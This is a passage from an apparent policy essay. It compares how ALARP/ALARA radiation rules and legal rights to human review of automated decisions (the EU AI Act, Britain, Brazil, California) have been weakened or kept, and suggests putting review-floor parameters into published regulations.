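| EU AI Act | Delay | Oversight duties start later and more existing systems escape them | Parliament and the Council, under a tight deadline |
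| British ALARP in nuclear regulation | Proposed changes to how regulators apply the test | Operators might spend less on very small risks | People able to assess technical guidance |
| US ALARA | Presidential order and changes to department rules | The Energy Department drops the duty to go below dose limits | The public in formal rulemaking, but hardly anyone when orders are unpublished |

Among the rights-based rules, lawmakers have weakened the limits on automation more than the right to request a human reviewer. Britain loosened the limits but kept human intervention on request, and the Council's May draft would do much the same. This is consistent with the difference in cost, since few people request a review. The right can therefore remain in law while almost every decision is made without a person seeing it. Brazil is the exception, because it dropped the requirement for a human reviewer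 even when someone requests a review.

Taking cost into account does not necessarily help a rule survive. ALARP has lasted more than 75 years, which suggests employers find it tolerable, but the Energy Department abandoned the American equivalent rather than adjust it. EU lawmakers delayed the AI Act's flexible oversight duties before most companies had tried to comply with them. Cost-sensitive rules may attract less opposition in ordinary times but still be vulnerable when a government decides that an industry is strategically important.

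The comparison cannot show how often such rules survive, since it includes only seven and most were chosen because someone weakened them or tried to. A fair test would start with every comparable rule in force in, say, 2018 and follow each one. Lawmakers have also been adding rights. The EU's platform work and consumer credit directives both expand human review, and California's rules on automated decision-making apply from 1 January 2027, as Rijo notes. Radiation differs from lending in ways that affect the politics. Nuclear developers are few and well organised, while the people exposed to small doses are scattered and may never know whether a precaution would have helped them. Refused borrowers are scattered too, but they know they were refused.

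The clearest difference is that opponents can more easily notice when lawmakers weaken a rights-based mandate than when they weaken a proportionality-based floor. Anyone can see that lawmakers have deleted "by a natural person" from a statute, but a new disproportion factor in technical guidance means little to someone who has not worked through an example. Lawmakers could make a review floor easier to defend by putting the factor, the value of a wrongful refusal and the method for measuring errors into published regulations, and requiring consultation before anyone changes them. Regulators would then be slower to correct a bad estimate or respond to a better scoring system, and a lender might have to pay for some unnecessary reviews until they do.
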